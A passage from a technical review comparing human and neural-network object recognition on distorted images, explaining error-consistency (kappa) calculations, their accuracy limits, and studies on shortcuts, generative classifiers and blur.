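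In a conference abstract, *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result for a different kind of distortion. They added noise confined to particular bands of coarse or fine detail and found that many recent models outperformed people. They credited large datasets, larger models and altered training images, but warned that benchmarks like this do not fully capture human vision.

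### Ordinary corruptions, graded by what people see

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 7,718 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk on 14 common corruptions, including frost, brightness changes, and several kinds of noise and blur. Participants did the usual 16-category task, with a 200 ms display and a mask.

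Their main complaint about earlier benchmarks was that a few fixed settings cover the range of damage badly. The same increase in brightness can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one. They therefore graded each picture by its visual change,

Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF),

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the information in the original picture a viewer could still extract. A Δ of 0 means no visible loss and a Δ of 1 means that nothing is left. By this measure, ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise covers only 44% of the range and has almost no mild examples. Shen and colleagues drew settings at random to cover 87%, fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against Δ, and averaged over the whole range.

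They then scored each model by how far it fell short of people:

score = 1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the model's) / (area under the human curve).

A model scores 1 only if it is at least as accurate as the average person at every level of damage. As an invented example, suppose people average 80% and a model is 10 points behind them over half of the range and 10 points ahead over the other half. The model also averages 80%, but its score is 1 − 0.05/0.80, or about 0.94, because higher accuracy at some levels doesn't offset lower accuracy at others.

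None of the 21 models reached an accuracy score of 1, and strict scoring only partly explains this. Under Gaussian noise, people did better than the three best models until Δ exceeded 0.85, where the picture is nearly gone. The gap was largest for blur. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.64 on median blur, and 0.83 after the team fine-tuned it on a sample of about 12,000 images.

People in the study did about equally well with all four kinds of noise. Most models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, even though an average person would struggle to tell the two apart.

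### Why the verdicts differ

Viewing time can't explain the disagreement, because people had 200 ms in the study where they outperformed the models and 2.5 seconds in the one where the models outperformed them. The quality of the human data is also an unlikely explanation. Crowdworkers on uncontrolled screens should, if anything, do worse than students in a laboratory, although Shen and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their checks.

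The choice of models probably explains part of it. More than half of the 21 models were standard supervised networks, mostly ResNet-50s, and the CLIP model was fairly small. The strongest, DINOv2-giant, is a large self-supervised transformer, but the study did not include the EVA models that did best on *LAION-C*.

The type of distortion seems to matter at least as much. People's biggest lead was on blur, even though blurred photographs are common online, and blur was one of the five image sets in the 2021 benchmark where people stayed ahead of even the data-rich models. On Geometric Shapes, people trail the best models by more than 40 points, even though photographs covered by hundreds of shapes are much rarer online. One would not expect this pattern if web exposure were the main factor. Familiarity may well raise a model's score on a given distortion, as the work on renditions suggests,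 but it doesn't predict where the model will beat people, because that also depends on how hard the distortion is for people.

### Whether the best models fail more abruptly

Two observers with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. One may confuse cats with dogs and the other cats with trucks. In *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used such confusions to compare people with 18 models. All the human answers came from the 2018 and 2021 experiments.

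Their method borrows from information theory. From each observer's confusions they infer a cost for every possible error, so that a common confusion counts as cheap and a rare one as expensive. They then calculate the least information about the true category that the answers must carry to keep the average cost at or below *D*:

*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *Y*), subject to an average cost of at most *D*,

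where *X* is the true category, *Y* is the answer and *I* is the mutual information between them. The slope of this curve is the extra information needed for each further reduction in cost, and its curvature is how much that price varies along the way. Caglar and colleagues read a steep, strongly curved line as a sign of brittleness. (The slope is not the rate at which accuracy falls as noise increases, although they also found that people's slopes steepened gradually with noise while those of older CNNs rose sharply.)

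The researchers conclude that modern networks are steeper and more brittle than people even at the same accuracy. CLIP's accuracy, for example, was not reliably different from people's, but its typical slope was 1.38 times as steep. The detailed results are more mixed. Fourteen of the 18 models were reliably steeper than people, but the other four, which include Noisy Student and two large vision transformers, did not differ reliably in either slope or curvature. Those four also had the largest accuracy lead over people. When the researchers held accuracy constant in a regression, every family of models was steeper than people, so the best models may look humanlike on this measure only because they are more accurate.

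### Which version of the claim survives

At most, the evidence shows that a few large models now name distorted objects more accurately, on average, than a typical student does, even under distortions the models have probably seldom seen and when the student has time to look. This is a change since 2018, and training on the test distortions is unlikely to explain all of it.

On this evidence, models have not caught up with people on distorted images in general. They still trail people on blur and at most levels of ordinary noise. Saying that web-scale training closed the gap also overstates the role of web data. Web images did not make the ResNet version of CLIP robust, and the two best vision models on *LAION-C* did their main pre-training on only 30 and 38 million images. Web data does reach those two models indirectly, because the EVA method teaches a model to reproduce features from CLIP-type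 models.

A more direct test would be to remove every blurred photograph from a web collection, retrain the model, and compare it with people on the same blurred pictures, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for drawings. People would still have the advantage of a lifetime of seeing things out of focus.

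## How error consistency is calculated and what it can show

Two observers can be equally accurate and still recognize objects in different ways. A network that relies on fur and feathers and a person who relies on outlines might each name 80% of a set of animal pictures correctly. If the two worked the same way, they should also find the same pictures hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to test whether observers do. The idea goes back to David Green, who argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict a person's response on each trial. He also expected accuracy to become less useful for comparing models once they were good enough.

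The statistic itself is Cohen's kappa, which researchers in medicine and the social sciences use to measure how far two raters agree.

### The calculation

For each image, the researcher marks both observers' answers right or wrong and ignores which wrong answers they gave, so the formula is the same for 16 categories as for 1,000. In this invented example, a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a model gets 70 right, with the following overlap:

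| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong, which is (62 + 12)/100 = 0.74.

Two observers with these accuracies would agree on many images even if their errors were unrelated. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies, the expected agreement is

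*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the gap between chance and complete agreement:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32.

The person and the model missed 12 of the same images, whereas chance predicts 6. A kappa of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a kappa of 1 means they were right and wrong on exactly the same images. A negative kappa means they tend to miss different images.

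The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two unrelated observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of images by chance alone.

Wolff and colleagues give an equivalent formula that makes kappa's limits easier to see:

κ = 2(*r* − *p*₁*p*₂) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂),

where *r* is the share of images that both observers get right. Once the two accuracies are fixed, *r* is the only thing that can change.

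### How accuracy limits kappa

In the example, *r* can't exceed 0.70, because the model is right on only 70 images. If the person also got all 70 right, the two would agree on 90 images (70 right and 20 wrong), and kappa would be (0.90 − 0.62)/0.38, or about 0.74. No model with 70% accuracy can score higher against this person. In general, the highest possible observed agreement is 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

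The limit drops quickly as accuracies move apart. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give a bound that holds for any two observers whose accuracies differ by *d*:

κ ≤ (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²).

The highest possible kappa is about 0.80 when the two accuracies differ by 10 percentage points, 0.45 when they differ by 30 and 0.20 when they differ by 50. On the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2020, people averaged 87% correct and a ResNet-50 got 14%, so kappa couldn't rise above about 0.05. A value near zero then mostly reflects the network's poor performance on line drawings, which was already clear from the accuracies.

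High accuracy also causes a problem for kappa. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that kappa is zero whenever exactly one observer is perfect. If a person names all 100 images correctly and a model names 70, they agree on 70, the same number expected by chance. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. A model that approaches 100% accuracy on images that people find hard must therefore approach a kappa of zero, so no model can come close to the maximum on both accuracy and consistency.

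### Kappa as a rate of copying

A kappa of 0.4 is hard to put in everyday terms. Klein and colleagues interpret kappa by treating the model as if it copied the person's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images. On the rest, the model is right or wrong independently, at its own rate. If the model and the person have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share of copied results, so a kappa of 0.4 would correspond to copying on 40% of the images.

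For example, suppose a human and a model are each right on 75% of images, and the model copies the human's result on 40% of them. They agree on all the copied images and, by chance, on 62.5% of the others, so the observed agreement is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.775. Kappa is then (0.775 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.4.

When the two accuracies differ, kappa equals the copying rate multiplied by a factor that depends on who copies from whom. In the 100-image example, a kappa of 0.32 would arise if the model copied 37.5% of the person's results, or if the person copied about 29% of the model's. The factor is 1 if the observer being copied is right on half of the images. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, so that kappa equals the copying rate whatever the model's accuracy.

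The copying model helps researchers interpret kappa, and it does not imply that a network literally copies people. Researchers can also use it to simulate pairs of observers with a known kappa and find out how many trials an experiment needs.

### How precise the estimates are

A few images can change kappa a lot. If the person and the model in the example had missed 9 of the same images instead of 12, and their accuracies had stayed the same, kappa would have been 0.16 instead of 0.32.

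To measure this uncertainty, Klein and colleagues used bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa each time. They took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For simulated observers with equal accuracy and a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and it was wider for observers who were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The gap between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark is also roughly 0.2, and each condition has only 160 to 640 images. Small samples also lower the estimate when accuracy is very high, because a resample that contains none of one observer's errors gives a kappa of zero.

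Klein and colleagues then reanalyzed that benchmark, which has 17 datasets and 52 models. Its final score averages error consistency over human observers, then over the strengths of each distortion, then over the datasets. They resampled the trials 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time. People were still more consistent with one another than the models were with people, so noisy data does not explain the human-machine gap. The differences between models were less certain, since every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking.

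The ranking as a whole was fairly stable. Its average correlation with the resampled rankings was 0.88 by Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. About 94% of pairs therefore kept their order. A model near the top is very probably more consistent with people than one near the bottom, but showing that a new model beats the previous best by 0.02 would take much more data.

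Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks vision models by their resemblance to the brain, uses the same human data for part of its behavioral score. It does not store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated those answers with the copying model. They assumed that each vision model's accuracy was in the middle of the range consistent with its published kappa. A CLIP-trained vision transformer came first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

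These intervals don't account for the limits that accuracy places on kappa. People differ less in accuracy from one another than from most models, so kappas between people would tend to be higher even if everyone's errors were equally idiosyncratic. Qian and colleagues reanalyzed human and model answers to the line drawings and concluded that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency between people and networks. They probably don't explain all of it. In Wolff and colleagues' 2026 results, a CLIP model averaged 78% accuracy and people averaged 72%, but the model's kappa with people was 0.28, compared with 0.43 between people.

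### Designing the experiment

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. The 75% target is a compromise, because they also recommend 50% but people lose motivation when they fail half the time. It makes kappa slightly harder to interpret. If people are right on 75% of images, kappa is 0.88 times the copying rate for a model that is 10 points less accurate, and 1.15 times the rate for one that is 10 points more accurate. Klein and colleagues also ask researchers to report confidence intervals and test differences for significance.

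A thousand trials is feasible for a single condition. But at the pace of the 2017 noise experiment, running 1,000 trials at each of its eight noise levels would take about five hours per person, not counting breaks.

Geirhos and colleagues add that each participant should see the images in a different random order. People may make more mistakes as they tire, so if everyone saw the same images last, they would tend to miss the same ones because of fatigue rather than vision.

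Researchers should also calculate kappa separately for each level of difficulty. Suppose two observers are each right on 95% of the easy half of the images and 10% of the hard half. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, pooling the images gives a kappa of 0.72, only because both observers do badly on the hard half.

### Whether the wrong answers match

Error consistency treats all mistakes alike. If a person calls a bear a cat and a model calls it a book, both are wrong about the same image, and kappa rises as much as if both had said cat. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. When two students miss the same question, the teacher learns more by checking whether they chose the same wrong option.

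Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers got wrong. It is also a kappa, but calculated on the answers themselves. The observed agreement is the share of these images to which both observers gave the same wrong answer. The expected agreement is the product of the two observers' shares of answers in each category, summed over all categories.

The person and the model both missed 12 images. Suppose that on these images each answered "cat" six times, "dog" three times and "bottle" three times, and that they gave the same answer on 9 of the 12. The observed agreement is 9/12 = 0.75. The expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Misclassification agreement is (0.75 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.6.

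Xu and colleagues found many pairs of observers with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both observers did badly. They also found the reverse, mostly where accuracy was high. Their 2026 study found that people agreed unusually well on which very low-contrast pictures they could recognize, but gave different wrong answers to the rest. This may be because a nearly uniform gray picture doesn't suggest any particular wrong answer.

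Misclassification agreement needs even more data than error consistency because it uses only the images that both observers got wrong. Two observers with 95% accuracy and independent errors would both be wrong on only one image in 400. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues offer a coarser measure, class-level error similarity, for experiments in which people and models saw different images. It compares how often each observer mistakes one category for another. It needs only a table of these confusions, so researchers can apply it to older data.

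### Shared errors without a shared strategy

Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. They give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different steps but always produce the same sorted list, so someone who saw only the output couldn't tell which program had produced it.

Much of the agreement between models on ordinary photographs may come simply from a mixture of very easy and very hard images. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that every network they tested got the same 46.0% of the ImageNet validation set right and the same 11.5% wrong. If two networks made independent errors on the remaining 42.5% and each got 60% of those images right (an invented figure), their kappa over the whole set would still be about 0.50.

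A shared bias toward certain answers can have the same effect. If two networks label every image a bottle, as some nearly did under heavy noise, both are right on the bottles and wrong on everything else, so their kappa is 1 although neither has recognized anything. Qian and colleagues found strong biases of this kind in the networks' answers to the line drawings and traced them to the rule that converts 1,000 ImageNet categories into 16. When they replaced the rule with a new classifier trained on the networks' outputs, the very high consistency between networks largely disappeared.

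Qian and colleagues' measure avoids both this bias and the dependence on accuracy. They find the direction in an observer's internal activity that best separates two categories, such as boats and cars, and record how far along it each image falls. They then correlate these positions between observers. The correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys, using recordings from their visual areas, and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks. Two monkeys are a small sample, but the result suggests that the gap between brains and networks isn't just a side effect of how kappa is calculated.

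Sometimes observers make the same error because the image itself is misleading. Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest that mild distortions can create "false leads", which hide the true object and hint at a particular wrong one. A model could make the same error as a person while using different features, because shape and texture usually go together in photographs.

Changes outside the network can also raise kappa. Wolff and colleagues raised the CLIP model's kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37 by blurring the test images before giving them to the model. They argue that the blur imitates the loss of detail when people see a picture for 200 ms. If so, part of the original difference between CLIP and people came from the visual information they received rather than from how they recognized it.

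Two people with the same strategy won't reach a kappa of 1, because people sometimes blink, lose attention or click on the wrong icon. A kappa below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a shared strategy, so researchers judge models against human-to-human consistency. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), for example, uses the average kappa over all pairs of ten people who had named silhouettes.

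A model can still score higher than such an average. Suppose that everyone misclassifies the same 10 images out of 100, and that each person also misclassifies 10 others that nobody else does. The kappa between any two people is 0.375. A model that misclassifies only the 10 shared images has a kappa of about 0.62 with each person, because it makes their common mistakes without their individual ones.

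A high kappa is a reason to look more closely at how a model recognizes objects. The next step is to find pictures on which the possible strategies give different answers, such as one showing an object with the shape of one category and the texture of another.

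## Which images people and models get wrong

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency for sixteen standard CNNs trained on ImageNet and for people who had named the same pictures in earlier experiments. Three of the experiments, with ten people each, used altered pictures: outlines from an edge filter, black silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which give one object's shape the texture of another. An answer to a cue-conflict image counted as right if it named the shape. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But on outlines and cue-conflict images, agreement between networks and people was close to chance.

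The design of the networks made little difference to how closely they agreed. The highest kappa between any two, 0.793, was for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which are wired differently and have 121 and 18 layers. Part of this agreement probably came from the rule that converts 1,000 categories into 16. Qian and colleagues later blamed that rule for much of the consistency between networks on outlines.

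More accurate networks weren't reliably more humanlike. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs explained 0.1% of the variation in consistency with people on cue-conflict images and 0.3% on outlines. More accurate networks agreed more with people on silhouettes but less on undistorted photographs, for which there were only two human observers.

### A brain-inspired network that behaved like a ResNet

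The same team also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network whose designers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream" (the chain of brain areas that recognizes objects). It had the top score on Brain-Score and could predict which images monkeys take longer to recognize. If recurrence or similarity to brain recordings led to humanlike errors, CORnet-S should have made them.

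| Pair of observers | Kappa on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The errors of CORnet-S, a recurrent network, were no more similar to people's than ResNet-50's were, and slightly less similar than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. They were very similar to the errors of ResNet-50, which has no recurrence.

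The low values in the middle of the table are less informative than they look, because a large gap in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. A network that mostly names the texture is wrong on most cue-conflict images by definition, so its accuracy is far below people's. If people named the shape on 80% of the images and a network on 20% (invented figures), the highest possible kappa would be about 0.12. The similarity between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 is more informative, because two networks that mostly follow texture could still have differed in which images were the exceptions.

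Recurrence may still matter for humanlike errors. The result comes from one recurrent network, and people saw each picture for only 200 ms, which leaves recurrent processing in the brain little time to affect the answer.

### Twelve sets of images and five

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models and found the same clustering across a much wider range. On sketches, self-supervised networks, adversarially trained networks and vision transformers mostly made the same errors as ordinary CNNs. A few models trained on very large datasets were different. CLIP and SWSL (a CNN trained on 940 million images) were among the first models whose errors were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

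Averaged over all 17 sets of images, a large gap in error consistency remained between models and people. On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, which included noise, low contrast, rotation and eidolons, the errors of more robust models were no more humanlike than those of less robust models.

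The five sets where accuracy helped are also the five where people were still more accurate than the best models. This suggests that the limits on kappa explain some of the split. On sketches, improving moves a model toward human accuracy, so its highest possible kappa rises. On noise, the best models were already more accurate than people, so improving moves them further from human accuracy. But a higher limit doesn't force kappa to rise. A model could have matched people's accuracy on sketches while missing entirely different ones, but the data-rich models didn't do that.

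### Shared shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that models fail on the same images because they learn the same shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training photographs but isn't part of the object, such as the grass behind a cow. On this account, any model flexible enough to find the shortcuts in ImageNet will use them, whatever its design, and will fail on pictures where they point to the wrong label. People don't learn from ImageNet, so they would have no particular reason to share those failures.

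The team drew two predictions from this idea. First, two copies of the same network trained on different datasets should agree less than two different networks trained on the same dataset. Second, ResNet-50 should agree more with a flexible model, such as a small vision transformer, than with BagNet-9, a network that can use only tiny patches of the image. The table gives the kappa between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other models, including a second ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs restyled as paintings.

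| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Restyled pictures | Outlines | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same dataset | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Second ResNet-50, restyled photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five sets, though the first held only narrowly on silhouettes and the second only narrowly on cue-conflict images. The researchers acknowledged that the hypothesis could still be wrong. The compared models probably differ in accuracy as well as in shortcuts. For example, a network trained on restyled pictures should do much better on restyled test pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50, which lowers the highest possible kappa between them. The experiment also didn't identify any particular shortcut.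 It supports the view that training data matters more than design, but it is weaker evidence about what the models learn from the data.

### Errors on invented distortions

Four years later, *LAION-C* compared people's and models' errors on its six new distortions. Error consistency ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same range as for older models on the older images. The paper concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more humanlike, and that the best ones succeed through "super-human" strategies that probably include using the background.

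The range doesn't establish that, though it may be right. On the Geometric Shapes distortion, the most accurate of the fully reported models was right on 81.0% of pictures and the average person on 34.3%. Those accuracies limit kappa over all five strengths together to at most 0.22, even if the model recognizes every picture that the person does. A kappa of 0.4 isn't low, since people average 0.43 with one another on the 2021 benchmark, although that benchmark used different pictures and viewing times.

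### The case for a generative classifier

All the models discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they go directly from an image to a category. A generative model learns to produce images instead. In the 19th century Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain infers what probably caused the light reaching the eye, and many vision scientists take this to require an internal model of how objects look. Until recently nobody could compare generative and discriminative models on difficult photographs, because only discriminative models could recognize what was in them.

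Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers and ran them on the 2021 benchmark. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the researchers add random noise to it and ask the model to restore it, given the text "A bad photo of a dog". They do the same for each of the other 15 categories. The answer is the category whose restored picture comes closest to the original, which is the *y* with the smallest average value of

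*w*ₜ ‖*x* − *x̃*(*x*ₜ, *y*)‖²,

where *x* is the original image (or, for Stable Diffusion, a compressed code for it), *x*ₜ is the version with an amount *t* of noise added, *x̃* is the model's restoration and *w*ₜ is a weight that favors light noise. The third generator, Parti, calculates directly how probable the image is given each text.

Imagen's kappa with people was 0.31, higher than any earlier model's. CLIP scored 0.28, and ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters trained on 4 billion images, scored 0.26. On cue-conflict images, the generative models' errors were more like people's than like the discriminative models'. Imagen had no training in classification, so its humanlike errors looked like evidence that human vision might also work generatively.

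The study's other results fit that conclusion less well. Stable Diffusion scored 0.26 and Parti 0.23, so neither beat CLIP. Imagen matched people on blurred pictures but did much worse than people when only fine detail remained. Jaini and colleagues suspected that removing noise leads diffusion models to rely on coarse structure, so they trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise to see whether it would become more humanlike. The network followed shape more often, but its kappa with people rose only from 0.21 to 0.24. When they also added noise to the test images, kappa fell to 0.18.

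### The effect of shrinking the picture

Wolff and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation based on image resolution. The version of Imagen in the 2023 study accepts only 64 × 64 pixel images, while most of the other models receive 224 × 224. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, so Imagen classified slightly blurred pictures while most of the others classified sharp ones.

To test this, they took a large CLIP model with no generative component and, without retraining it, had it classify test pictures that had been shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again. Its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's. An ordinary blur raised kappa to 0.37. As the blur grew stronger, kappa rose and then fell once the model could no longer recognize enough of the pictures.

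| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shape bias (third column) is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict. It also rose with blur, from 0.60 to the human level of 0.96.

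Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average, which could by itself have raised error consistency (kappa). But making the task harder isn't enough to raise it, because when the researchers removed coarse detail instead of fine detail, accuracy dropped sharply and error consistency was low. Blurring improved consistency for almost all the other models tested and across the different distortions. Other groups had trained models on blurred images, with much smaller gains.

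The experiment shows that a model can make errors as humanlike as Imagen's without a generative objective. The objective may still have contributed to Imagen's own result, and testing that would require a version of Imagen that accepts larger pictures. Shrinking also can't explain why Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape biases of 93% and 92% in the 2023 study, since they received unshrunk pictures of 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels, respectively. But their error consistency was unremarkable, so shrinking remains the best explanation for why Imagen stood out on that measure.

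### Why blur makes errors more humanlike

The human eye and the first stages of visual processing also lose fine detail. Vision scientists measure this loss by finding the faintest contrast at which people can see striped patterns. The contrast sensitivity function describes how this threshold varies with the width of the stripes and how quickly the pattern changes. With unlimited time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When a pattern appears only briefly, they are most sensitive to wider stripes, and the finest stripes are the hardest to see.

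Wolff and colleagues calculated the contrast sensitivity function for a 200 ms display and found that a blur with a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels matched it best. The same width had given the highest kappa. When they used the function itself as the filter, kappa was 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur.

The contrast sensitivity function provides better evidence than the learned filter in the last row of the table, because it comes from experiments with striped patterns published in 1979 and could not have been fitted to these answers. The researchers fitted the learned filter by adjusting 12,544 numbers to make CLIP's errors match people's, using all of the benchmark's nearly 12,000 images. The result was a kind of blur, which is reassuring, but its score of 0.38 may be slightly inflated because they kept no images back for testing.

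If this explanation is right, giving CLIP about as much detail as a person gets in 200 ms closed 0.09 of the 0.15 gap in kappa. It is unknown whether this also holds for longer viewing. With more time, people would make few mistakes, many of them from lapses of attention, so there would be little to compare.

### The best possible score

The accuracy limits described earlier also apply to the benchmark as a whole, and Wolff and colleagues worked out how high a model could score. Suppose a model is right on a fixed share *p* of the images. Its average kappa with people then depends only on which images those are, and it is highest if the model is right on the images with the largest values of

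*w*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*T*ⱼᵢ − *q*ⱼ) / (*p* + *q*ⱼ − 2*pq*ⱼ),

where *q*ⱼ is the accuracy of person *j*, and *T*ⱼᵢ is 1 if that person named image *i* correctly and 0 if not. In other words, the ideal model gets right whatever most people get right. (ChatGPT derived this formula, and the researchers checked it.) They repeated the calculation for every possible *p* in each of the benchmark's conditions and combined the results into a frontier, a curve of the best achievable pairs of accuracy and error consistency.

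The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This is above the human average of 0.43 because an ideal model would make only the mistakes that people share. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible consistency falls to zero. The OpenCLIP models in the study followed a similar pattern and tended to be most consistent with people when their accuracy was close to human accuracy.

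A model could be more accurate than people while relying on the same features, simply by losing less of the detail when it takes in an image, as the researchers' own blurring experiment suggests. The researchers think that a machine with superhuman accuracy must be using features that people don't use, and that the conflict between accuracy and consistency is therefore more than arithmetic, but this doesn't quite follow.

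### Mild and severe distortions

Averaging over all strengths of a distortion mixes easy images with nearly impossible ones. Xu and colleagues separated these using their scale of human difficulty. They compared 31 models with people under mild distortions (near-OOD) and severe ones (far-OOD), excluding distortions so severe that people could only guess. For each model, they averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement (how often two observers give the same wrong answer), then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

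Under mild distortions, CNNs and models trained on images with captions (CLIP and BLIP) were more humanlike than vision transformers. Under severe distortions, the caption-trained models and the transformers were more humanlike than the CNNs. With strong blur or noise, the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

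A possible explanation is that texture and shape still indicate the same object under mild distortions, so CNNs can match people's errors while relying on texture. Severe distortions destroy the fine texture first, and transformers depend on it less. Xu and colleagues proposed this explanation but didn't test it. The limits on kappa could also produce part of this pattern, since CNNs recognize very little under heavy blur or noise, while transformers are often more accurate than people under mild distortions.

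The caption-trained models also learned from far more images than the CNNs did, and the transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The finding is therefore better evidence that rankings change with difficulty than that one design is better than another.

People's errors changed in the same way. Which categories they confused depended more on how hard a condition was than on which distortion it used. Under mild distortions, people tended to misclassify the same images, probably ones that were already slightly ambiguous. As the distortions became more severe, their errors varied more from person to person, which left a less consistent human pattern for models to match.

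### From errors to strategies

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that two observers can't be using the same strategy if their errors overlap no more than chance predicts, but this follows only if both receive the same information. A person who takes off their glasses will misidentify different pictures without changing how they recognize objects. Similarly, the CLIP model had the same weights at a kappa of 0.28 as at 0.37, and only the sharpness of its input differed. A low kappa shows that two observers differ somewhere between the image on the screen and the answer, but not whether the difference is in the input, the features or the final choice of category.

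Models with similar accuracy can still differ in their error consistency with people. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images averaged 73% accuracy on the benchmark, almost the same as people and as CLIP with blurred pictures. Its kappa with people was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the blurred CLIP. Differences in average accuracy can't explain this gap, although the models' accuracy could differ more on particular distortions.

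On undistorted photographs, the agreement between people and models can look much higher. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), psychologists at the University of Plymouth tested 398 people and six models on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions, each showing one of nine kinds of object. CoCa, which learned from images and captions, and two vision transformers reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.82 with people, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for CNNs. For people who took the test twice, the median kappa between their two attempts was 0.85.

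These values can't be compared with the 0.43 between people on the distorted images. The Plymouth kappa appears to measure whether two observers chose the same category, so every picture they both name correctly counts as agreement. People were right on 86% of the pictures and CoCa on 92%. Even if their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 79% of the pictures, and with nine equally common categories that would give a kappa of about 0.77.

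When people and models both misclassified a picture, their wrong answers often differed. They differed most often in an experiment where people could type any name but models had to choose from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the difference in available answers caused part of the disagreement.

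## Human accuracy on newly photographed test sets

Two test sets from 2019 use new, unedited photographs to measure how well models perform under natural distribution shifts, whereas most of the laboratory tests used edited pictures. Researchers have collected human answers for both test sets.

### A second ImageNet

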